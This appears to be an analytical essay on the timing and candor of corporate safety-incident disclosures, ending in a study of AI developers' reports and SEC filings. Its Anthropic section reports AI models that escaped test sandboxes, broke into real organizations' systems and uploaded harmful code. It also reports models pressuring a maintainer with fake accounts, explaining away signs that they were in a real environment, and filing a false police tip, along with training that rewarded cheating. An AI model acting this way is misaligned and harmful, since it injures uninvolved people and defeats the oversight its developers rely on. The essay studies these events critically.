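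Awesome Capital's *Are Friday Drug Safety Alerts Deadly* (2022) describes how the researchers then looked at reports of side effects that named the drug as the main suspect, one, three and six months after the alert. They estimated that moving a Friday alert to another weekday would reduce all side effects from the drug by 9% to 12%, serious complications by 6% to 15% and deaths by 22% to 36%. The effect was smaller over longer periods, as one would expect if the news reached doctors eventually, but late.

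The data count reported side effects, not confirmed injuries, and a well-publicized alert may lead doctors to report side effects they would otherwise have ignored. That would make alerts on other weekdays look less beneficial than they are, so it can't explain the result. A more serious worry is that Friday alerts may concern different drugs from alerts on other days. Nobody assigned the alerts to weekdays at random, and the similar finding about share prices depended heavily on which companies made Friday announcements.

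The FDA issues these alerts, but drug companies may influence their timing. Friday was the most common day for alerts from 1999 to 2016, and companies that had lobbied the agency were 49% to 56% more likely to have alerts about their drugs come out on a Friday. Companies that lobby also tend to be large and to sell many drugs, so this doesn't prove that they asked for Friday alerts.

The timing of an AI incident disclosure matters more when customers have to act on it themselves. If a developer can repair a model on its own servers, customers are safer as soon as it does so, whenever they hear about it. But if hospitals have to withdraw an agent's permissions, or people are running a faulty model they downloaded to their own computers, missing a notice on Friday evening leaves them exposed. A patient could be hurt over the weekend, which is a more serious harm than the money a shareholder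 may lose by reading the news on Monday.

### Boeing's statements about the 737 MAX

Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down. In September 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million, and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, $1 million, to settle charges that they had misled investors. The SEC (2022) based its case on two sets of statements.

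A month after the first crash, Boeing issued a press release that Muilenburg had edited and approved. In it, Boeing picked out facts pointing to pilot error and poor maintenance from an Indonesian government report, and said the 737 MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". The release didn't mention that an internal review had found MCAS to be an ongoing "airplane safety issue", or that Boeing had already begun to redesign it. About six weeks after the second crash, Muilenburg told analysts and reporters that nothing had slipped through the certification process, although he knew of information that called this into question.

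The SEC found that Boeing and its former chief executive had been negligent, and neither admitted nor denied the findings. The provisions they broke, Section 17(a)(2) and (3) of the Securities Act, cover the sale of securities and don't require proof of intent. They applied because Boeing was still selling bonds, according to *Aircraft Company Agrees to Pay $200 Million for Misleading Investors*. AI developers that keep raising money to build data centers would often be in the same position.

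Securities law applied to Boeing's public statements, but not to the design of MCAS or the decision to leave it out of pilots' manuals. If Boeing had only offered condolences after the first crash, the SEC would have had a much weaker case, even though airlines and pilots needed to know about the internal review more than investors did. Airlines and pilots would have had more than three months to use that information before the second crash.

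The money also went to investors, through a fund the SEC set up for those harmed by the statements. In May 2024, five and a half years after the press release, the SEC approved a plan for distributing it (SEC's *Order Approving Plan of Distribution* (2024)). The bereaved families' compensation came from other sources, including a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department over deceiving the aviation regulator about MCAS. That settlement totaled $2.5 billion, including a $243.3 million fine, according to Air Freight News. About $500 million was for the families.

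The Boeing case is a good analogy for a developer that publicly vouches for a model while its own staff are repairing a known danger, but a poor one for incidents that nobody outside the company has seen. After two crashes, investigators from several countries searched Boeing's files and could compare its public statements with its internal ones. Investigators would not search a developer's files this way if its model deceived its testers without causing visible harm.

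### Crash reports from automated vehicles

Automated vehicles are AI systems, and since 2021 NHTSA's Standing General Order has required their makers to report crashes to the federal government. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving (as in Waymo's robotaxis), and Level 2 driver assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human supervises (as in Tesla's Autopilot). A crash can fall under the order if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The company doesn't have to decide whether the system was at fault, which removes an easy reason not to report.

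At first, companies had to report a serious crash within one day of learning about it and send an update by the tenth day. Serious crashes included those in which someone died or was taken to a hospital, an airbag went off, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist. Companies reported less serious crashes of fully automated vehicles monthly. Changes that took effect in June 2025 extended the one-day deadline to five. Companies also no longer had to report driver-assistance crashes that counted as serious only because a vehicle needed towing, or minor crashes of automated vehicles that caused less than $1,000 in property damage.

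NHTSA publishes the reports, but lets companies ask it to withhold three items as confidential business information: the software version, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Tesla routinely had all three withheld, while Waymo allowed its written accounts to be published. Without these items, outsiders can learn that a crash happened but little about why.

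The reports have still been useful. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into 2.4 million Teslas after finding four reports of crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust with the company's "Full Self-Driving" software on, including one that killed a pedestrian. It would be hard to connect four such crashes among millions of cars if only local police knew about each one. Researchers at Waymo also used the company's reports to estimate that, over 7.1 million miles without a human driver, its robotaxis had a rate of injury crashes about 85% lower than that of human drivers.

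That calculation needed mileage figures, which the order doesn't require. A company with 50 crashes in 10 million miles has a better record than one with 10 crashes in 1 million, but would look five times worse from the published reports alone. Some companies also detect more of their crashes. In the first ten months of data, Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 reported driver-assistance crashes. Tesla had many cars with driver assistance on the road, and they sent crash data to the company automatically, while other makers often had to wait for a customer to complain. An AI developer that monitors its agents more closely than its competitors do would look worse for the same reason.

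Reporting deadlines have also been hard to enforce. In August 2025 NHTSA began examining why Tesla had submitted many reports several months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had since fixed.

Even so, a car crash is much easier to regulate than most AI safety incidents. It happens at a definite time and place, it leaves physical damage, and the other driver or the police usually know about it. The order mostly leaves out near misses. California required companies testing automated cars to report each time a human had to take over, but companies interpreted the requirement differently, so nobody could fairly compare their figures. Reports of agents exceeding their limits would probably have the same problem, at least until regulators defined what counts as a limit.

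### What Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA the next day, within the deadline, but left the dragging out of both that report and its ten-day report. Cruise staff had also arranged to show officials a video of the crash. According to an investigation that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, they planned to rely on the video to reveal the dragging. Poor internet connections may have kept some officials from seeing it, and nobody from Cruise pointed it out, although more than 100 employees already knew about it.

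California's Department of Motor Vehicles learned of the dragging from another government agency, and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. The financial penalties came later and were small:

| Authority | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million |
| Justice Department, for a false report meant to influence a federal investigation | November 2024 | $500,000 |

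Cruise's penalties totaled about $2.1 million. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024. GM cited the time and money needed to expand in a competitive market, so the incomplete reports weren't the only cause, but Cruise had never recovered its position from before the crash.

Cruise met its first deadline with a report that hid the worst part of the event, so a short deadline does not guarantee a useful report. The omission came out within weeks because there was a video and an injured woman, and more than one agency was asking questions. An AI developer, by contrast, often holds the only logs of an incident and may be the only one who knows it happened. California could also take Cruise's cars off the road by suspending a permit, a far heavier penalty than the fines. SB 53 requires no permit to release a frontier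 model, so a developer that sent the state a similarly incomplete report would mainly risk a fine of up to $1 million.

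## Anthropic's incident reports before and during its share offering

Cruise had to answer to several agencies that could compare what they knew about its crash, but no agency had similar information about Anthropic's model failures in 2026, so the company mostly decided for itself what to publish about them. Between July and October it published five posts about AI safety incidents and the changes it made in response. All five appeared after it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC and before that statement became public.

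| Date in 2026 | Share offering | Safety reports |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, June 1 | Anthropic announces its confidential draft | |
| Thursday, July 30 | | Anthropic reports three break-ins by its models during tests |
| Tuesday, August 4 | | The UK AI Security Institute reports an incident in its own tests |
| Monday, August 31 | | Anthropic describes changes to its testing and training |
| Wednesday, September 9 | | Anthropic reports a fourth break-in and revises its explanation |
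| Saturday, September 26 | The last 30 days before the public filing begin | |
| Friday, October 9 | | Anthropic reports milder incidents, including a false tip to police |
| Friday, October 23 | | Anthropic and the UK institute each publish an analysis of the institute's incident |
| Monday, October 26 | Anthropic files publicly | |
| November 2 and 17 | Anthropic amends the filing | |
| Thursday, November 19 | Trading begins | |

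### Three break-ins that nobody had noticed

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records. According to its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began reviewing 141,006 test runs on July 23, stopped all hacking tests that day, and had found three incidents by July 24. The company tried to contact the three affected organizations on July 27, but still hadn't reached one of them when it published the report on July 30.

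In the tests, a Claude model had to break into a made-up company's computers. The models were told that there was no internet connection, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises, had left one open. The models then entered real companies' systems. In the most serious case, they gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model uploaded harmful code to a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. The earliest incidents dated from April. Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic reached had noticed anything.

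Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer's model predicts that bad news from elsewhere will lead a silent company to disclose its own trouble, to show that it is smaller than investors fear. Anthropic did list several differences between its incidents and OpenAI's. For example, its models had used a connection that was already open, while OpenAI's had exploited an unknown software flaw. The study of car recalls also found that companies lose less when they announce a recall after a competitor than when they go first.

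Both explanations assume that the company already knew its bad news and was holding it back. By Anthropic's own account, it had known for six days. OpenAI's disclosure seems to have prompted Anthropic's search, and the report followed within a week. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, could check these dates. By September, Anthropic had agreed to give METR access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information with it.

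### A first explanation that didn't last

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It meant that people had set up the tests badly and that the models had acted largely as expected given their instructions. The company was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models stopped its attack after concluding that the target was real.

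The emphasis had changed by August 31. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both weak security and the models, which had tended to explain away signs that the internet was real and had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic had paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and suspended some riskier kinds of training for several weeks. It had also built a monitor that blocks a model's attempts to leave a test and alerts a person. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that OpenAI had also paused some work over safety concerns.

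On September 9, Anthropic withdrew much of the July explanation. Its researchers had restarted the models from different points in the incidents and changed the evidence the models saw. Stronger hints that the exercise was real made little difference to the behavior of Claude Mythos 5, the model that uploaded the harmful code. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The model that had stopped on its own kept attacking in most of the reruns, so its good behavior in the July account may have been luck. Anthropic wrote that it had wanted to publish quickly, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they had written.

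The difference between the two explanations matters to investors because a badly configured test is cheap to fix, while a habit of explaining away evidence could appear in any product built on the model. In a simulated version of the code-uploading incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic thought such actions were unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack and the released models have extra safeguards.

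If the shares had gone on sale in August, the prospectus might have repeated the more reassuring account from July. Buyers would probably have had no legal claim over what Anthropic learned afterwards. Because the preparation took longer, Anthropic had time to correct that account before anyone relied on the prospectus.

The September post also added a fourth break-in, carried out in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search had missed a batch of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR, as SecurityWeek also reported. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, about 2% of the total. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity".

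That last phrase did not rule out milder incidents, and a month later Anthropic reported several. The sentence was accurate, but a reader could have wrongly concluded in September that nothing else had happened. Securities lawyers argue about half-truths of this kind, though this one would probably not create liability because the qualification was stated openly.

### The incident that a government tester published

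The second public report of the summer came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, and Anthropic did not control it. AISI had run one hacking exercise 122 times on several models, with internet access deliberately switched on. It found that agents had taken unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and an OpenAI model took the other two. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The Record quoted AISI's admission that its own "evaluation design choices" were partly to blame.

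AISI numbered the incident INC-2026-07-28-01, which suggests a discovery date of July 28, a week before publication. Anthropic took six days over its own first report, about as long as AISI, a public body with no shares to sell. Nothing in the July dates suggests that the offering slowed Anthropic down.

Anthropic did not publish its fuller analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), until October 23, 80 days after AISI's first report. Anthropic wrote that the model's actions had "impacted real people and organizations", while AISI (2026) considered, in an analysis published the same day, that no real-world harm had resulted. In the most serious case, the model had submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. A maintainer who has to deal with this has been affected, even if the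 code never runs.

In between, relations between the company and AISI had become less open. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported on September 9 that, for the first time, AISI had been unable to test a new Anthropic model before release. An outside tester can publish a failure on a date that the developer doesn't choose, so a company preparing to sell shares has a reason to avoid outside testing. Anthropic may also have had a more innocent reason, since it had just paused outside hacking tests and asked the organizations that run them to accept new precautions. AISI's practice of leaving internet access on would not have met those precautions by default. The published facts don't settle which reason mattered.

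### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Late on Saturday, July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a Philadelphia Police Department web form for tips about unsolved murders. It wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the page contained no description of the killer.

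Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms.

For ten weeks neither the company nor the police knew about the tip. Anthropic discovered it on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), a small site's account that draws on a local television station. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reported that the company told the police on Wednesday, October 7, and said it would publish a report that Friday. Officers then found the message among the website's records. The system had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's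 Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". If Novaknown's date is right, they waited 81 days, 72 for Anthropic to detect the tip and nine for it to notify them. The nine days are harder to excuse, because in July Anthropic had contacted affected organizations three days after finding the incidents, with a weekend in between. It had more people to tell in October, since several cases involved websites of federal, state and local agencies and it also briefed the White House. But it gave the police two days' warning of a report it had already scheduled, which suggests that it chose when to tell them partly based on the publication date.

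The tip did little damage because it went to spam. If a detective had received it, the police might have spent part of those 81 days looking for a witness who didn't exist.

No disclosure rule clearly covered the case. Nobody died or was injured, so it wasn't a critical safety incident under California law, and a false message on a police website doesn't affect the value of a company of Anthropic's size. If the statutory deadlines had applied from September 28, Anthropic would have met California's 15-day deadline of October 13. New York's 72-hour deadline would have been October 1.

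Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covered the tip along with several other kinds of behavior, such as getting around a fee or an access restriction to reach data. It described the cases as having "minimal real-world impact" and as much less severe than the summer's break-ins. Anthropic named none of the organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. But organizations that a developer notifies can still identify themselves. The police did so in their own statement, so the public learned the city and the website on the day the report came out.

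### How long each step took

| Incident | Happened | Anthropic found it | Anthropic told those affected | Anthropic published it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three break-ins | From April | July 24 | July 27 (two of three reached by July 30) | July 30 |
| Fourth break-in | January | August | By September 9 | September 9 |
| Police tip | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | October 9 |

Anthropic took far longer to find the incidents than to disclose them. The fourth break-in, in January, went unnoticed for at least six months, and the earliest of the other three for 12 to 16 weeks. Once Anthropic knew about an incident, it disclosed it within six days in July and within 11 days in October. It disclosed the January break-in nine to 39 days after finding it, depending on when in August staff did so.

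A rule that sets a deadline from the date of discovery would therefore have changed little. Even an instant report of the police tip would have come 72 days after the event. Dye's model of withheld information shows the same weakness, because investors in it give a silent developer the benefit of the doubt when it may not have looked. Anthropic largely had not looked until July 23. The company admitted on August 31 that its spring security effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. It had generally reviewed only a sample of their transcripts afterwards.

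The table can include only incidents that Anthropic found and chose to publish. Anthropic published those reasonably quickly, but the table can't show how many others remain undiscovered.

### What the prospectus told investors

Anthropic's registration statement, published on October 26, devoted 93 pages to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. One expert said in that article, "This is not an ordinary technology risk". Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) quoted the filing's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) also began with the existential danger.

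These warnings concern the future, while the research posts describe past events in detail. The September post identified the model that had broken into a system and reported how many times the same thing had happened and that each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Someone who read only about the prospectus would have learned much less of this. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a writer who follows AI developers, opens with ten takeaways on matters such as the company's finances, who controls it and its plans for AI that improves itself. None is about a particular incident.

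One of the hypothetical risks had already come true in a narrower form. SecurityWeek's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported Anthropic's warning that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. In its August 31 post, Anthropic had reported that by the spring of 2026 it was producing training tasks faster than its systems could check them. Some tasks rewarded a model for cheating, and some training runs had accidentally used the model's private reasoning, which can teach a model to hide it. In April the company froze changes to these tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for repair. Human reviewers had also wrongly dismissed some automatic warnings.

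The Ninth Circuit's rulings on Google and Facebook make it risky to warn that something may happen when it already has. Anthropic would have good answers to a claim that its warning misled investors. The August post was public, so it was part of the total mix of information, whereas Google had kept its flaw secret. The warning also concerns safety measures in general, which is much broader than a backlog in checking training tasks. A court would read the whole section, and a plain acknowledgment elsewhere in it of past unauthorized actions would weaken the claim further.

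Mowshowitz complained instead that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones, and is "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He thought Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. The format partly explains the tone, since the filing lists even a warning about human extinction among the reasons the shares might do badly. But securities law did not prevent a blunter warning, and Anthropic had written more bluntly about its models' behavior on its research pages.

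On November 2, Anthropic amended its filing to say that an internal threshold concerning AI-accelerated research might be met "imminently". The general direction was already public. Mowshowitz had identified recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, as the core business plan in the first version, and had noted the claim that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without it. The amendment added how soon a threshold might be met, which matters under the probability-times-magnitude test in *Basic* because distant and imminent possibilities call for different treatment.

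Either Anthropic's expectations changed in the week between the two versions, or the first version left something out. SEC staff may have asked for the sentence. The SEC normally publishes its correspondence with a company some weeks after the offering, and those letters may show whether they did.

### Whether the dates suggest strategic timing

Two of Anthropic's five posts appeared on a Friday. If a company picks weekdays at random, each post has a 20% chance of falling on a Friday, and the chance of at least two in five is:

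1 − 0.8⁵ − 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴ = 1 − 0.328 − 0.410 = 0.262

Two or more of the five posts would fall on a Friday by chance about 26% of the time. Five posts are too few for the test to detect much. Three or more Fridays would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so only four or more would be clearly unusual. But a company that deliberately aimed for Friday with half its posts would reach four or more only 19% of the time.

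A suspicious reader could look only at the last 30 days before the public filing, when both posts came out on Fridays. The chance of that is 4% if the dates are independent, random weekdays. But Anthropic published the October 23 post jointly with AISI, so it probably didn't choose that date alone. The other post came out on October 9, the Friday before the Columbus Day weekend. Its page is timestamped 16:09 UTC, shortly after noon in New York. Companies have been most inclined to release unscheduled bad news in the evening, so noon was a poor choice if Anthropic hoped to avoid notice. CBS News had a story that afternoon, and ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) followed on the holiday Monday.

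Anthropic dated its August post the 31st, but an Axios story dated September 1 said it came out "today", so it may have gone up on Monday evening. Neither day is a Friday, so the Friday count is the same either way, though an evening release would fit the after-hours pattern slightly better.

The quiet period is a better test than weekdays because it allows a clear prediction. If lawyers were holding back safety reports, Anthropic should have posted less often after September 26, when the easiest exemption from the offering rules no longer applied. Instead, it posted slightly more often, with three posts in the 58 days from July 30 to September 25 (one every 19 days) and two in the following 30 days (one every 15).

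Anthropic found the police tip two days after that date, so it could not have reported the tip earlier. It could easily have waited until after the first day of trading, seven weeks later, because almost nobody else knew about the tip. The other incidents in the October report may have been older, and if so, the company may have had more choice about when to publish them.

The tip took 11 days to publish, compared with six for the July break-ins. More careful legal review of drafts could explain the difference, but coordinating with several agencies and the White House could easily account for the extra five days.

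### Other reasons to publish

The offering could have encouraged disclosure. Strict liability for the registration statement gave Anthropic a strong reason to find its problems and disclose them before October. The confidential draft of June 1 can't have described the summer's break-ins, because the company hadn't found them yet. Later drafts should show when its lawyers decided that the break-ins belonged in the prospectus. However, fear of liability doesn't explain why the posts were so detailed. Anthropic could have gotten most of the legal protection from a few careful sentences in the prospectus, without publishing test results that showed newer models still misbehaving about 30% of the time.

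Safety law explains less of Anthropic's incident reporting. *Deviant Machines* found that nearly all such incidents appear to fall outside California's definition of a reportable incident. The European AI Office may have been entitled to reports on some of them, but those reports would have been confidential.

The people who already knew about the incidents probably mattered more. By July 27, Irregular and two of the three affected organizations had heard about the break-ins, and any of them could have told a journalist. Anthropic published three days after giving that notice and two days after telling the police about the tip. Once a developer has warned those affected, it has less to gain from public silence, so a duty to notify victims may also bring incidents to investors' attention. AISI's report had a similar effect, since Anthropic could hardly avoid discussing an incident that a government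 had already described.

Anthropic also has a reputational reason to disclose. SecurityWeek noted that Anthropic presents the offering itself as a step toward reducing the dangers of AI. A company that sells itself as careful would suffer more than most if outsiders exposed a hidden failure. Candor can also be good marketing. Lang and Lundholm found that companies tend to disclose more in the six months before selling shares, and Anthropic's run of posts began less than four months before trading. But the companies they suspected of hype were promoting themselves, and telling investors that a product broke into strangers' computers would be an unusual form of promotion.

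Finally, Anthropic was making such reports routine. It already published system cards and risk reports, and on September 9 it promised a regular process with "clear criteria for what we report and when we report it". If it publishes those criteria, investors will be able to infer more from its silence, because they will know what it would have reported. It will also face more legal risk, because when a listed company promises to report certain incidents and then doesn't, its silence may be treated as a half-truth rather than an ordinary omission.

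Critics can read the record less generously. Anthropic first blamed the test setup and compared itself favorably with OpenAI, and it took 41 days to correct that explanation. It rated the severity of its own incidents and did not name those affected. It told the police about the false tip nine days after finding it. AISI, which had embarrassed it in August, reportedly lost early access to its next model. Anthropic's last safety post came just a weekend before a prospectus full of warnings about future dangers.

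In its defense, Anthropic looked for incidents that their victims hadn't noticed, and published them when no law clearly required it to. It corrected its first account, published the transcript of the code-uploading incident so that others could build on its analysis, and invited METR to investigate. METR's initial agreement ran for eight weeks. If the review began around September 9, those weeks would have ended in early November, between the public filing and the first day of trading, when a company with something to hide would have good reason to avoid an outside investigation.

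The evidence suggests that Anthropic did not suppress incidents. Critics have a stronger case about how it described them, because the July post portrayed the models too favorably. Anthropic also should have called the police earlier.

It is unknown how Anthropic would have behaved without an offering. Every post came after the June draft, so there is no comparable run of reports from a time when it had no plans to sell shares. OpenAI disclosed its own incident first and is still private, but it doesn't provide that comparison either, because it had submitted a confidential draft six weeks before the disclosure and was then also preparing to go public.

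## Other AI companies' filings, share prices and lawsuits

Anthropic published most details of its 2026 incidents on its research pages, not in SEC filings. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have filed annual reports throughout the AI boom, and in late 2026 two groups of researchers checked such reports against public records of AI incidents.

### Which incidents appear in filings

In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) matched 307 incidents from 2019 to 2026 to 21 listed American companies, using the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on media reports. They then searched each company's 8-Ks, 10-Ks and 10-Qs from the 12 months after each incident. Companies disclosed only four incidents (1.3%) as specific events. In three other cases, the company disclosed a legal consequence without identifying the incident behind it.

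These seven disclosures mostly involved large costs or formal legal proceedings. Zillow, which had used pricing software to buy houses for resale, reported an impact of about $304 million. General Motors reported about $478 million for Cruise, more than 200 times what Cruise paid in fines over its incomplete crash reports. Harm to other people seems to have mattered less. Companies made substantive disclosures about two of the 42 most severe incidents and five of the other 265, too few to show whether severity makes a difference.

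Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, used a larger sample and a much looser test. They sorted incidents from three databases into 24 types of risk and checked whether each company's risk factors mentioned the same type. For 1,901 incidents, they could check the risk factors from both before and after the event. Claude models did most of the sorting and agreed closely with a human coder on two samples of 100.

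By this test, companies disclosed half of the incidents. For example, Alphabet passed for a November 2024 incident in which its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, because its filings already warned of that type of risk. It failed for changes it made to its search engine that month, which cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. A company can pass without mentioning the incident, so the result is compatible with Chincholikar and Chawla's much lower figure. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%).

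The kind of harm made a large difference. In the table, system failures are errors, breakdowns and security weaknesses, and social harms include disinformation, damage to the news media and concentration of power.

| Company | System failures of a type disclosed beforehand | Social harms of a type disclosed beforehand | Other incidents whose type the company disclosed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
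| Alphabet | 66% | 0% | 12% |
| Meta | 61% | 4% | 6% |
| Microsoft | 60% | 0% | 19% |

Allmendinger and colleagues think companies disclose a harm when someone can hold them liable for it. A person whose private data leaks can complain to a regulator or sue, but nobody in particular has a claim when false stories spread through a country. Scams are a useful test of this explanation because they seriously harm identifiable people, but American law largely protects platforms from liability for what others post. Companies never disclosed the relevant risk for 42% of fraud incidents. When companies did disclose the risk of an AI system failing, they usually named only themselves as the injured party.

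The researchers couldn't observe what each incident cost, so they can't rule out that companies left out some expensive ones. Company size probably also affects disclosure, because few single incidents would be material to a company as large as Amazon or Apple. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of its 72.

Companies also rarely added to a warning after the risk materialized. Of the 845 incidents whose type the company disclosed both before and after they occurred, 45% led to no change in the passage and 44% led only to edits that added nothing about the risk. Tesla was more specific after a fatal crash, naming its Full Self-Driving feature in a July 2022 filing. Meta added AI agents to its risk factors without acknowledging that the risk had already materialized. In the Ninth Circuit, such an omission can make the warning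 a half-truth.

Filings cover more types of risk than they used to. The share of incidents whose type never appeared in them fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but the improvement came mostly from broader warnings written in advance. Allmendinger and colleagues point to a precedent in cybersecurity, where companies' risk factors used to help predict which of them would suffer breaches. After the SEC issued guidance in 2011, companies began disclosing cyber risks whether or not they were especially exposed, so the disclosures became less useful for predicting breaches and gave investors less information about any particular company.

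### How specific the warnings are

The length of a filing's risk factors is a poor guide to how much the filing reveals. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic's risk factors took up 93 of the 335 pages in its registration statement (28%), while those of SpaceX, which owns xAI and its Grok chatbot, took up 38 of more than 250 (at most 15%). SpaceX's filing also has to cover rockets and satellites.

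The passages about dangerous models that the Associated Press quoted from Anthropic's filing all describe what could happen. Anthropic warned in one that an incident at any frontier developer could cause a public backlash that hurts Anthropic's business. But in its passage on data centers, Anthropic acknowledged that construction "has prompted public controversy".

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argued that the filing describes harms only as possible costs to Anthropic. He proposed a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about harms to everyone else. His own register of AI harms includes people who lost professional skills by relying on AI, which he did not find mentioned in the prospectus. Chakravorti was promoting that register, but his complaint fits the pattern in other companies' filings.

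Three studies of annual reports measured how common and how detailed AI warnings have become:

- Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 American 10-Ks. The share of companies mentioning AI as a risk rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024.
- The Autonomy Institute found that 380 of the S&P 500 companies added or expanded descriptions of AI risk in their 2025 filings, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Unpacking the AI Risks Disclosed in 2025 SEC Filings*.
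- Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, classified 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 British companies. The share mentioning AI risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025.

Only the British study measured how generic the warnings were. To count as substantive, a passage had to explain how something could go wrong and give concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. A warning that AI regulation "may affect our compliance obligations" would get a middle rating because it names a problem but gives no details. Of the 643 reports that mentioned AI risk in 2025, 67 (10.4%) were mainly substantive, 78.5% were in the middle and the rest were boilerplate. The substantive share has stayed near 10% since 2023, so the number of detailed warnings has grown only because more reports mention AI risk.

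Jaworski and Sutton also looked for harm that had already happened. Their software often flagged passages that described no such harm, so they read every passage it flagged. Only four of the 9,821 reports described a real incident caused by AI.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues closely read the AI passages in 50 companies' filings but did not measure how much of the language was boilerplate. They noticed that the ten largest technology companies tended to blame possible harm on outsiders who might misuse their models or supply faulty data, and rarely acknowledged that their own design choices could contribute. Fear of liability may explain some of this, since admitting that a model is unreliable could help a plaintiff.

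### How share prices respond to AI failures

If share prices fell sharply after AI incidents, companies would have a strong motive both to prevent incidents and to hide them. The evidence on how much prices fall is thin. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reported an average short-term abnormal return of −21.04% after AI incidents at five American financial companies. Other companies in the industry lost 0.13% over three days. With only five companies, one large fall can dominate the average. If one company's shares fell 85% and the other four fell 5% each, the average would be −21%.

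Share prices also fell on average in a larger sample of 120 failures of AI services at listed companies, with bigger losses at small companies and in more recent years. Allmendinger and colleagues cite work by Jiang, Neyland, Wang and Zhang (2026), who found weaker share price reactions when the company had already disclosed the risk, possibly because investors had allowed for it. If so, companies have a financial reason to publish broad warnings, even ones too vague to help anyone avoid harm.

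The best-known earlier example is Alphabet, whose shares fell nearly 8% on February 8, 2023, a loss of about $100 billion. Google had advertised its new Bard chatbot with an answer that wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. The mistake hurt nobody, but Microsoft had unveiled its own AI search engine the day before, and investors were reacting to fears that Google was losing its lead at least as much as to the error.

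Other studies measure how investors price AI risk in general. *The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) ranked American companies outside the technology sector by their environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores. From the trading day before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, to ten trading days after it, the lowest-scoring fifth had an abnormal return of −2.9%, compared with about +1.0% for the highest-scoring fifth.

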